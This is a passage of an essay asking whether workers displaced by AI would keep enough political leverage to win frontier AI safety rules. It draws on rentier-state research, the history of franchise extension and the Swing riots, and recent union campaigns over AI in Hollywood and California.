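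The link between welfare support and voting may not be simple, though. *The Welfare State, Turnout, and the Economy* (1992), a study of 29 countries, concludes that economic hardship raises turnout where the welfare state is either very limited or very developed, and lowers it in countries between those extremes.

The design of the benefit could matter as much as its size. Campbell contrasts Social Security with welfare for poor families. Welfare recipients took part in politics even less than their incomes and education would predict, which she blames on the demeaning process of proving that they qualified. Nearly all retired workers receive Social Security, and many feel they've earned it by paying taxes on their wages. If AI led to a universal guaranteed income, people might defend it much as retirees defend Social Security. If they instead had to keep proving to officials that no employer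 wanted them, they might feel ashamed and stay away from politics.

People replaced by AI would probably start with much weaker organizations than retirees have. AARP, the main American lobby for older people, has tens of millions of members and earns a great deal from insurance sold under its name. An organization of unemployed people could also collect small dues from millions of members if they had a reliable income, but someone would have to start it. Unions could help do that while they still had money and staff.

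Retirees have two other advantages. Most of them voted for decades while working, whereas many people replaced by AI might be young. Nearly everyone also expects to grow old, so workers have a reason to protect pensions even when it costs them money. Workers might feel less sympathy for unemployed people if they thought their own jobs were safe, although that would change if AI clearly threatened everyone's jobs.

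If people replaced by AI became as powerful as retirees, they might not use that power to demand AI safety. Retirees' best-known victories have protected their own pensions and health insurance. People living on a guaranteed income funded by taxes on AI companies might oppose any safety rule that could shrink their payments, much as workers have opposed safety rules that threatened their jobs.

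## Do governments listen less when they no longer depend on taxing workers?

Politicians need votes, but governments also need money, and today they get most of it from people with jobs. If machines did most of the work, governments could get most of their money by taxing the companies that own the machines, and would have less reason to look after people.

Rentier states already depend little on taxing their citizens, and political scientists have argued for decades about how this affects their politics.

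### Governments that live on oil

The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya have at times got more than half of their revenue from selling oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes three ways in which this income might protect rulers from their citizens:

- Low taxes. A government with plenty of oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, which gives them less reason to demand a say in how it spends. The idea comes from early modern England and France, where, many historians argue, people demanded representation because kings were trying to raise taxes.
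- Patronage. The government can spend the money on keeping people content, so that fewer of them push for democracy.
- Weak opposition. It can use the money to stop businesses and civic groups from becoming independent enough to challenge it.

Ross also considers a theory that people gain bargaining power against elites as they move into jobs that need special skills. More people move into such jobs as most economies grow, but an oil boom can make a country rich without creating many of them.

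The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted the argument about taxes. He saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes had led to revolts, but not to pressure for democracy.

### The same argument about AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this theory to AI. They think elections are only part of the reason governments serve their citizens, and possibly the smaller part. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The argument about taxes goes roughly like this:

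1. Governments rely on taxing their citizens, so it pays them to support education, skilled work and innovation.
2. As AI does more of the work, AI generates more of the economy's income and therefore more of the tax revenue.
3. Governments then gain less by investing in people and lose less by neglecting them.
4. Politicians do less of what voters want, and taking away people's rights becomes less costly.

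If AI replaces most workers, governments would almost certainly get less tax revenue from investing in people. It's much less certain that politicians would then ignore voters, since American retirees have great political influence even though most of them earn no wages.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a blunter version of the argument. Drago and Laine say powerful institutions care about people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or otherwise. AI would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but governments would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

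They expect the effect to be stronger than it has been with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run the government. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind countries that didn't.

The example of schools overlooks voters, who want schools whether or not schools pay for themselves. Votes are one of the two reasons Drago and Laine give for institutions to care about people, so their conclusion holds in a democracy only if votes lose their influence too. They accept that institutions and culture can resist economic incentives for a long time, but they expect the incentives to prevail eventually. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies became rigidly hierarchical and that industry later favored freer ones. These changes took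 centuries, so they are weak evidence about the years in which governments will be deciding how to regulate frontier AI.

A guaranteed income wouldn't remove the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lived on payments from the government, they would lose economic leverage over it and it would gain leverage over them. People who objected to government policy would depend on that same government for their rent and groceries.

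### How much would workers still pay?

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes linked to employment. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average member gets about half its tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages. Company taxes supplied only 11.5% in 2022, according to Drago and Laine.

To see how this could change, suppose a government taxes income from work at 25% and income from capital at 15%, and has no other taxes. The amounts below are percentages of national income, except in the last column.

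| Labor share | Tax from work | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Workers' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 6 | 21 | 71% |
| 30% | 7.5 | 10.5 | 18 | 42% |
| 5% | 1.25 | 14.25 | 15.5 | 8% |

When labor's share of income falls from 60% to 30%, tax revenue falls by only a seventh, because the government still taxes the income that has moved to capital. If the economy also grew by about 17%, revenue would return to its original level, but workers would supply only 42% of it.

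The government could also make up the loss without growth by raising the tax on capital from 15% to about 19%. Workers would then supply only 36% of revenue, so the government would depend on them even less.

The 71% figure understates how much governments need workers today. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, most factories and offices would shut down, and governments would lose the revenue from taxing capital as well as wages. In the distant future that Restrepo describes, people's work only adds to what machines produce, so capital would still generate tax revenue if everyone stopped working. If the labor share were 5%, the government would lose 8% of its revenue.

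### What governments could tax instead

In *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out how governments could raise money as wages become less important. They show that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most a labor tax can raise approaches zero as a share of output. They add that the money might run short just when more people need support.

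As long as people still did most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, including AI services people buy for themselves. A steady consumption tax falls on spending from both wages and wealth, and it doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on profits can.

AI systems might eventually use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital directly if that happens. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4% a year. If AI capital were worth $100 trillion, a 4% tax would raise $4 trillion in the first year.

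So governments have ways to avoid running out of money. But Korinek and Lockwood analyze what a government should do if it wants people to be well off. They don't address whether governments would still want that, and better taxes wouldn't guarantee it.

Consumption taxes would keep everyone a taxpayer, but a government can collect tax from people without depending on them for revenue. Suppose it gives someone $20,000 a year, and taxes take a fifth of whatever that person spends. The government gets back at most $4,000, so it would be at least $16,000 better off if it stopped paying.

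### Does oil keep countries from becoming democratic?

Ross tested the theory on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. After he adjusted for factors such as income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier, oil exports were associated with lower scores. For a country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait, the estimated loss was about 1.5 points.

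Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't. This fits the theory, because farming needs many workers and brings the government little money directly.

Taxes explained only part of the pattern. Countries that relied more on domestic taxes tended to be more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. Ross also combined taxes on company profits with taxes on personal income and sales, so his results can't show whether a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would behave like an oil state or an ordinary one.

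A bigger problem with Ross's study is that countries with oil may differ from other countries in lasting ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. When Ross accounted for such differences by looking only at how each country changed over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reports in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They collected data going back to 1800 and followed countries over time. Only eight of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no general resource curse.

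Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that the curse exists but began recently. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, which raised their share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, by one estimate the paper cites.

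From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Haber and Menaldo had correctly noted that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, but the rest of the world was changing faster.

This reply is fairly persuasive, since the theory is about money that governments receive, and most received little before the 1970s. But Ross was defending his own earlier work, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which year the change is dated to. If it is dated to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they can't prove that the takeovers caused the change.

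If the oil studies are right, it matters who ends up with the profits from AI. A government that taxed those profits heavily could become something like an oil state. If the companies kept nearly everything, the government would be poor and the companies very powerful. That might be just as bad for citizens, but the oil studies don't measure it.

### Autocracies and democracies

Most of this evidence is about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. Andersen and Ross note that in other studies, oil income helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) also found that windfalls had no effect on the political systems of democracies. In Ross's original study, the predicted harm from a large oil discovery was smaller for richer countries. A discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower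 the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

The history of oil is rather reassuring for the United States, but it suggests that AI revenue could help the government of China, the other leading developer of AI, resist pressure to become more democratic.

Living conditions can also differ widely between autocracies with similar resource income. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Oman's rulers may have spent more on their people partly because they feared revolt. Citizens couldn't vote the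 ruler out in either country, so even Oman's success doesn't show that people could have insisted on a safety rule their government disliked.

Democracy scores are also too crude to settle the question about AI. A country could keep free elections and a perfect score while its government paid less and less attention to what the public wanted on technical subjects such as testing AI models.

### Do people who pay taxes watch the government more closely?

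The rentier theory also predicts that citizens who don't pay for the government are less likely to monitor it. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) tested this with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that gets most of its money from outside sources. Some people paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of its revenue came from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls.

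The people who paid were more willing to monitor the government and less likely to support the politician in charge. They seemed to feel that the budget was partly theirs, but there was little evidence that they were more willing to take part in politics. The people who hadn't paid were less interested in learning about government spending, though they were no more tolerant of waste.

Other researchers later reran the analysis using Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications. This makes errors in the analysis less likely, but it doesn't show that the result would hold elsewhere. *Accountability and taxation* reports a later experiment in which taxation also increased people's demand for accountability, but only when both of the tested features of taxation were present.

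Paler's exercise was brief and used a simulated tax, so it is limited evidence about how people would behave over a lifetime without wages. Still, the results suggest that it could be worth having everyone pay some visible tax even if the government didn't need the money, because paying might help people see the budget as their own. This would make them more watchful, but it wouldn't give the government any more reason to fear losing their contribution.

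### What Norway shows

Norway is the best-known case of a country that found a lot of oil and stayed democratic. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. It already had honest officials, working courts and a press that followed what the government was doing. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic didn't.

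This is good news for today's democracies, which would also have courts, elections and a free press before any AI windfall. Drago and Laine are less optimistic, because they think few countries are as well governed as Norway and such institutions are hard to build quickly.

But Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and most of the rest comes from an economy that needs workers. In the example above, workers supply 71% of revenue before AI takes over their jobs and 42% after the labor share has halved. Norway is probably closer to the first case. Its experience shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall while the government still depends on its people, but no established democracy has had to manage without that dependence.

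Norway's oil also lay under the Norwegian seabed, so companies that wanted it had to accept the country's taxes and rules. AI companies can build data centers in other countries, which gives them more leverage when a government wants to tax or regulate them.

### Would people still own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people wouldn't lose their economic power just because they lost their wages. Somebody has to own the machines, and by default the owners will be human. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. So humanity as a whole could stay rich and in charge, provided the AI systems did what their owners wanted.

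This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own almost nothing. The essay acknowledges that governments would have less incentive to put citizens first, and that a small number of investors, executives and officials could end up with most of the power. That would be enough to weaken the public's ability to demand AI safety, even if humans still ran everything.

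The essay also argues that because the change would be gradual, people could see it happening and respond, with much better AI to help them. But a public that waited until the government no longer needed its taxes would have less to bargain with than it has now, so the argument is more convincing if people respond early. It would also help if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests, as the essay suggests, because this might make it much easier to follow the government's actions and organize against them.

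In the comments, Kulveit replied that income from shares or public payments depends on the government to protect property and collect taxes, so people would rely on it more. The essay's author answered that people already rely on it for this. A commenter defending Kulveit's point replied that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. This seems right, and it also applies to bargaining, because it's easier to stand up to a government when you have another way to make a living.

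Kulveit also warned that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings had lost much of their power through rebellion rather than letting it slip away. That is a fair correction, but taxes were a large part of why they lost it. Charles I needed money that Parliament could refuse him. If he had had his own source of revenue, such as oil, he might not have had to call Parliament at all.

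### Money for regulators and reasons to listen

Lower tax revenue could weaken AI safety rules by leaving regulators short of money, but this is probably a minor problem because regulators are cheap. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, costs a little over $600 million a year, or about 0.01% of federal spending. A government that had lost a seventh of its revenue could easily protect an AI regulator of that size from cuts. It could also charge AI companies for inspections, as the FDA charges drug companies fees to help pay for its reviews. However, a regulator that depends on these fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

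A much larger problem is that the government might come to depend on taxes from AI companies' profits. Suppose these companies earn 2% of national income today and pay the same 15% tax as other owners of capital. They would supply about 1.4% of government revenue. If a pause in frontier AI development cut their profits by a fifth, the government would lose only about 0.3% of its revenue.

If the labor share fell to 30% and AI companies earned half of all capital income, they would supply 29% of revenue, and the government would lose nearly 6% of its revenue from the same pause. The US federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year, so it would lose about $300 billion, almost 500 times OSHA's budget.

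These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a government could easily afford AI inspectors and still not want them to find problems. As Kulveit and colleagues note, AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation. A government that relied on their profits would share that incentive. If it also paid millions of people a guaranteed income, a pause would be even harder to afford.

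Such a government would also lose more from a disaster that shut the industry down, so it might want some safety rules for its own sake. But it would be much like the firms in Wright's model of regulation, which want enough rules to protect their profits. A long shutdown would hurt its budget, but much of the harm to the public wouldn't affect the budget at all.

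## Would those in power still have reason to fear unrest?

A government that no longer needed people's taxes might still fear unrest. People don't need jobs to block a road or storm a palace, and unemployed Americans won relief payments in the 1930s partly because officials feared disorder. Whether automation would end that fear depends on why governments fear unrest. Most of the research on this is about how ordinary people got the vote.

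### Why elites shared the vote

At the start of the nineteenth century, only a small minority of British adults could vote, but by 1928 all men and women could. This is puzzling, because the politicians who extended the franchise were mostly rich and could expect poor voters to tax them. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the first big reform in 1831, he said he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution."

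In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) think Grey's motive for extending the vote was the usual one. An elite can offer an angry crowd money, but the crowd knows the money will probably stop once it goes home. The vote lasts and lets a poor majority set taxes for itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) counted this paper among the work that earned the two, with Simon Johnson, the Nobel prize in economics.

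Suppose that in their model a poor person earns 10 a year, and taxing the rich could add at most 5. A revolution would destroy a lot of wealth but still leave each poor person with 12 a year. With the vote, poor people get 15 every year and have no reason to revolt. Without it, they get 15 only in years when they can credibly threaten a revolution, and 10 in other years.

If they can make that threat one year in ten, they average 10.5 over the long run. That is less than 12, so handouts won't stop a revolution and the elite has to share the vote. If they can make it eight years in ten, they average 14, and handouts are enough.

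So people whose power is brief may win a more lasting concession than people who are always powerful. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but not real democracy. Britain and France had weaker labor movements but gave more people the vote.

### When is it cheaper to concede?

An elite can also use force, or do nothing and hope that a revolt fails. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, work out when it would rather share power. In simplified form, both of these have to be true:

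- cost of conceding < chance that a revolt succeeds × what the elite would lose
- cost of conceding < cost of repression

Suppose the elite has $100 billion to lose and a revolt has a 40% chance of succeeding. The expected loss is then $40 billion. If conceding costs $20 billion and repression costs $30 billion, the elite concedes.

It's hard to measure how afraid an elite was, so Aidt and Jensen looked at revolutions in other countries. These could frighten a government and encourage its opponents even if nothing had changed at home. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe and made hasty concessions to the crowd outside his palace, including a wider franchise.

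Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75% higher odds that a country would reform its franchise. These results held after Aidt and Jensen adjusted for income, education, war and other factors. But a revolution abroad can spread the idea that ordinary people deserve the vote, and that effect is difficult to separate from rulers' fear of unrest.

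### The farm workers who smashed machines

The evidence most relevant to AI comes from English farm laborers who were losing work to machines. Threshing by hand, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of about five.

In the Swing riots, which began in August 1830, laborers burned barns and haystacks, smashed threshing machines, demanded money from farmers and sent threatening letters in the name of the mythical Captain Swing. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) found that riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with known threshing machines and 13.6% of those without. Riots were less common near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work.

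Machines might have been more common in places that were already restless, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and soil affects where farmers grow it. Parishes with more heavy, clay-rich soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, which suggests that the machines helped cause the riots.

Most of the riots happened between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was close to a referendum on Grey's reform. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Reformers' share of seats was about half a percentage point higher for each additional riot. Nearby riots didn't predict the 1830 results, so the rioting probably wasn't just concentrated in places that already favored reform.

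Aidt and Franck say their main estimate explains about half of the reformers' gains, but that seems too high. By their figures, the riots raised the reformers' average share of seats from 42.9% to 48.1%, and the actual share in 1831 was 56.6%, so the riots explain a little under two fifths of the gain. Some of their other methods give estimates large enough to explain all of it.

Fear of violence seems to have mattered less inside Parliament. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck examined the March 1831 vote in which the reform bill passed the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important role. Violence in cities had some influence on how members voted, but violence in the countryside didn't. Voters who had seen haystacks burning nearby may have been more frightened than politicians in London.

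The rioters themselves gained very little. Troops put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences. The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants, but not to farm laborers. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have wanted a limited reform to keep radical leaders from joining forces with the poor.

People who lose work to machines can therefore still frighten those in power. The laborers did so mainly by destroying property, which they could do even if no employer needed them. But the people they frightened chose what to concede, and the concession didn't directly help the laborers. A government frightened by unrest over AI might similarly offer cash payments or ban the replacement of certain workers, without regulating frontier AI.

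### Soldiers, skilled workers and changing values

Fear of revolution is only one explanation for the spread of the vote, and Moritz von Knebel doubts that it was the main one in his review of the research, *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026). His evidence is mostly about gun ownership. Countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic than others, and although Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, they needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

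This isn't a very good test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which is about riots, strikes and crowds rather than private gun ownership. The Swing rioters did most of their damage with fire and hammers. But von Knebel describes two other reasons elites might have shared power.

One explanation is that those in power extended the vote because they needed soldiers. Before drones and missiles, winning a big war took a huge army, and it was easier to raise one from people who had political rights. Most European countries that adopted universal suffrage did so around a major war. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to franchise reform.

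The other is that employers needed educated workers, which made elites more willing to accept things that poor voters already wanted, such as free schools. But von Knebel points out that a factory owner who paid taxes for schools might wait decades for the benefit, and most of it would go to other employers.

If any of these three explanations is right, automation could weaken elites' motive for sharing power, because each depends on ordinary people being able to fight, work or cause trouble. Automation would matter less if elites had shared power because they came to think it was fair. Acemoglu and Robinson reject that explanation for why poor men got the vote, since the same ideas had circulated in Europe for decades before Sweden and Germany became democratic. But they accept it for British women. Although some suffragettes bombed railway stations, Acemoglu and Robinson don't think they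 posed a serious threat of revolution.

They treat women differently because women's suffrage didn't threaten to move much money from rich to poor. This might be encouraging for AI safety. A rule requiring companies to test their models would cost most rich people outside AI companies very little, and an AI catastrophe would harm them too. So a public that couldn't frighten anyone into raising taxes might still persuade people in power to accept a testing rule. A long pause in AI development would be harder to win if much of those people's wealth depended on AI.

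### What would automation change?

A forum essay on the future of democracy applies Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to a world where machines do nearly all the work. It argues that everything in the elite's decision would shift against the public:

- Unrest would be less threatening. Strikes and refusing to serve in the army would lose their force if employers and generals had machines instead.
- Repression would be easier, because machines could break up protests.
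- Conceding would cost the owners of the machines more. A large class of people living on government payments might demand much more redistribution, and owners would no longer gain anything from having a healthy, educated workforce.

In the earlier example, suppose the chance of a successful revolt falls from 40% to 5%, the cost of repression falls from $30 billion to $2 billion, and the cost of conceding rises from $20 billion to $50 billion. The expected loss from a revolt is then $5 billion, which is more than repression costs, so the elite represses the protesters. If only the chance of a successful revolt had changed, the elite would do better to ignore the protesters than to spend $20 billion on a concession.

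Automated repression could be an especially big change, because until now repression has depended on people who might refuse to take part. In Germany in 1918, army units joined the revolt, and the old elite had to accept democracy. A government with reliable police robots wouldn't face the risk of them joining a revolt. Von Knebel adds that AI could make surveillance cheaper, which would help a government stop even peaceful protests before they grew.

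He also suggests that if small groups could get autonomous weapons, governments might fear unrest more and again have reason to keep the public content. But this would be a terrible way to preserve people's leverage, since terrorists could get the same weapons.

The essay calls the period between industrialization and full automation a "valley" in which democracy can flourish. Democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for only about two hundred. The essay argues that industrial economies suited democracy because workers had gathered in cities where they could organize, and because factories were harder to divide up than land, so their owners had less to fear from poor voters. An automated economy would end those conditions.

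This is plausible, but there are several reasons for doubt.

We can't infer much from the historical record about how long democracy will last. The essay notes that witch-hunting in Europe rose and fell within a couple of centuries, while Christianity and Islam have lasted well over a thousand years. It's hard to say which of these democracy resembles. The essay also acknowledges that the theory leaves out culture and can't explain many historical cases.

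An automated economy might be easier to disrupt than the essay assumes. The essay argues that industrial elites feared unrest partly because damage spreads through long supply chains. Data centers and automated factories would depend on such chains too, and on power lines that a crowd could cut. Replacing workers wouldn't remove this vulnerability, though better security might.

Most importantly, the theory is about elites deciding whether to share power they already have. In today's democracies, elites would instead have to take the vote away or get around it. Soldiers, judges and officials might refuse to help, at least until machines replaced them too. The essay predicts that democracy will decline over centuries, which could be far too late to affect the first rules on frontier AI.

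Von Knebel still concludes that the automation of work, together with rising inequality, is the biggest of the threats he considers. He sees automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing causes. His paper reviews other people's research, and he warns that there have been too few modern democracies to generalize confidently about what sustains them.

### Would a richer society be more generous?

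Carles Boix is more optimistic, at least about rich countries. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), he argues that democracy has depended heavily on which kinds of workers new technology needs.

Early factories relied on unskilled, poorly paid workers, and factory owners were afraid to let them vote. In the twentieth century, assembly lines and large offices needed workers with more skills. Wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich became much less afraid of democracy. Since about 1980, computers have helped highly educated people most and replaced many workers in the middle. Politics has become angrier, but Boix sees little evidence that rich democracies are collapsing.

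He expects AI to remove one source of support for the welfare state. Schools and public health care used to provide companies with useful workers, but companies that hire few people may not want to pay for these services. The winners from AI might also gain enough political influence to block what most voters want. In the United States, the richest 0.01% of households provided 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012.

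On the other hand, AI could make sharing easier by making society much richer. Giving everyone $40,000 a year takes half of a country's income if the average income is $80,000, but only a sixth if AI triples that average to $240,000. Boix adds that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, so the owners of AI might not fight very hard against higher taxes. The forum essay predicts that they would resist more, because voters would ask for more. Either could be right, depending on whether people's demands grow as fast as the economy.

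Boix also thinks democracies tend to correct themselves. If a new technology hurts many voters, politicians have a reason to help them, either by paying for training or by blocking the technology. Job loss could therefore lead directly to limits on AI.

However, it only works if politicians still need those voters and can resist the people getting rich from AI. Boix's data show that rich countries have rarely been dictatorships since 1900, but nearly all of these countries needed large numbers of workers. The main exceptions are oil exporters, which need workers much less. His evidence is therefore much more reassuring about the next stage of automation, in which AI replaces some workers and makes others more valuable, than about an economy that needs hardly any workers.

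### Can safety rules outlast the power that won them?

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument suggests that people who expect to lose their leverage should use it to get something that lasts. A government frightened by mass layoffs might offer everyone a generous payment, then cut it once the protests ended and people were easier to ignore. A law on frontier AI would stay in force until repealed, and repeal takes time, votes and usually a public argument.

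But a safety law won't necessarily be as durable as the vote. The vote gave people power over later decisions, which they could use to protect the vote itself. A law that only requires companies to test their models gives the public no new power to defend that law. One that also lets people sue, or lets an independent regulator block a release, would be somewhat closer to the vote, because people or the regulator could still use those powers after the protests ended.

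Even the right to vote has sometimes been taken away. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that an elite can't take it back, because doing so becomes difficult once political parties have formed around the new voters. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup in 1851. Aidt and Jensen list Italy, Austria, Germany, Spain and Portugal among the countries that reversed democratic gains between the two world wars.

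Elites can also leave a right in place but give it little effect. In Germany after 1870, every man over 25 could vote, but landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside, and parliament couldn't appoint ministers. Aidt and Jensen note that elites elsewhere often widened the franchise for one chamber of parliament while keeping a veto in the other. British voters had no secret ballot until 1872, forty years after the Great Reform Act, so a landlord or employer could punish them for voting the wrong way.

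A government could do much the same to AI safety rules by appointing a regulator who never blocked anything, or by letting companies choose their own auditors. American coal miners had a strong law from 1969, but they needed an organized union to use it well.

Safety rules for frontier AI can become obsolete in a way that the right to vote does not. Suppose a law requires testing for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If companies later learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth as much, those models could escape the rule without anyone repealing it. The law would then need updating, and the public might have much less leverage than it had when the law first passed.

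## What have unions asked for on AI, and what have they won?

People with plenty of leverage might still not use it to get frontier safety rules. Unions publish their demands, so we can check directly what organized workers have wanted from AI companies and governments. They have mostly wanted rules for AI in the workplace, though a few unions have recently asked for more.

| Demand | Kind of rule | Result by early December 2026 |
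|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI scripts and digital copies of actors | Workplace | Won in the 2023 Hollywood strikes |
| Human oversight when AI helps fire or discipline people in California | Workplace | Vetoed in 2025, signed in a narrower form in 2026 |
| Privacy and safety standards for AI in schools | Neither (protects students) | Microsoft agreed in September 2026 |
| A tax on AI companies to help displaced workers | Neither (income and training) | Bill introduced in Congress |
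| No federal ban on state AI laws | Keeps both kinds possible | Ban defeated in 2025 |
| An AI regulator in Australia | Mostly workplace, partly frontier | Government announced one in November 2026 |
| A pause on frontier AI that could cause a catastrophe | Frontier | Nothing yet |

A union document that mentions "AI safety" may be about harm to workers. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* refers to AI safety laws and "existential risks," but the risks it describes are lost or worse jobs, threats to workers' safety and privacy, and violations of their civil and labor rights.

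### Unions were already weak

About 10% of American employees belonged to a union in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, down from about 20% in 1983. About a third of government employees are members, compared with about 6% of employees at private companies.

So much of the leverage coal miners had in 1969 disappeared long before AI could replace anyone. This makes the worry less dramatic, because AI can't take away power workers have already lost. It also means unions would be trying to influence some of the world's richest companies from a weak position. They are strongest among workers such as teachers, whose strikes would do little direct harm to an AI developer.

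Unions still matter in politics. The AFL-CIO's member unions represent about 15 million people, who can vote, donate and campaign for candidates.

### The Hollywood strikes

The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days starting May 2, 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined in July and struck for 118 days. Both unions wanted limits on AI and better pay, especially from streaming. When the writers first proposed limits on AI, the studios rejected them and instead offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

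The contracts that ended the strikes went much further:

- Studios couldn't count AI-generated text as a writer's work or as source material, so they couldn't use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit.
- They couldn't require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they handed over came from it.
- They needed an actor's consent to make and use a digital copy of the actor, and had to pay for it.
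- If they wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human, they had to notify the actors' union and give it a chance to bargain.

The unions clearly helped move the studios from offering meetings to accepting binding limits, which the studios did after five months in which they could hardly make anything. The strikers had a great deal of structural power because AI in 2023 couldn't replace a writers' room or a cast. Like the West Coast dockworkers in 1960, they bargained over automation while employers still needed people.

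The writers didn't get a ban on using their scripts to train AI models. Their contract only preserved the union's right to argue that such training was forbidden. The ban was the demand that came closest to regulating how companies build AI, but most of the leading developers weren't parties to the contract, so it wouldn't have bound them.

### California's governor changes his mind

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published the Workers First Initiative on AI, a set of principles covering stronger bargaining rights, training, copyright, transparency and limits on harmful uses of AI at work. The federation also called for workers to have a voice in AI research and development, so that the technology would suit the people who use it at work. The principles didn't include a call for tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

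The federation has pressed states to act on this agenda. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has considered similar bills twice. He vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even harmless software. Union leaders then told him that their support for any presidential campaign would depend partly on what he did about AI.

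On September 30, 2026, he signed the last of seven bills from the unions' list of nine, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) says that the bills he signed that day:

- ban employers from using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight and supporting evidence
- require employers to tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI
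- ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms
- ban AI that tries to read workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems
- keep licensed health professionals, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions

Newsom vetoed the other two bills, which would have protected health care workers.

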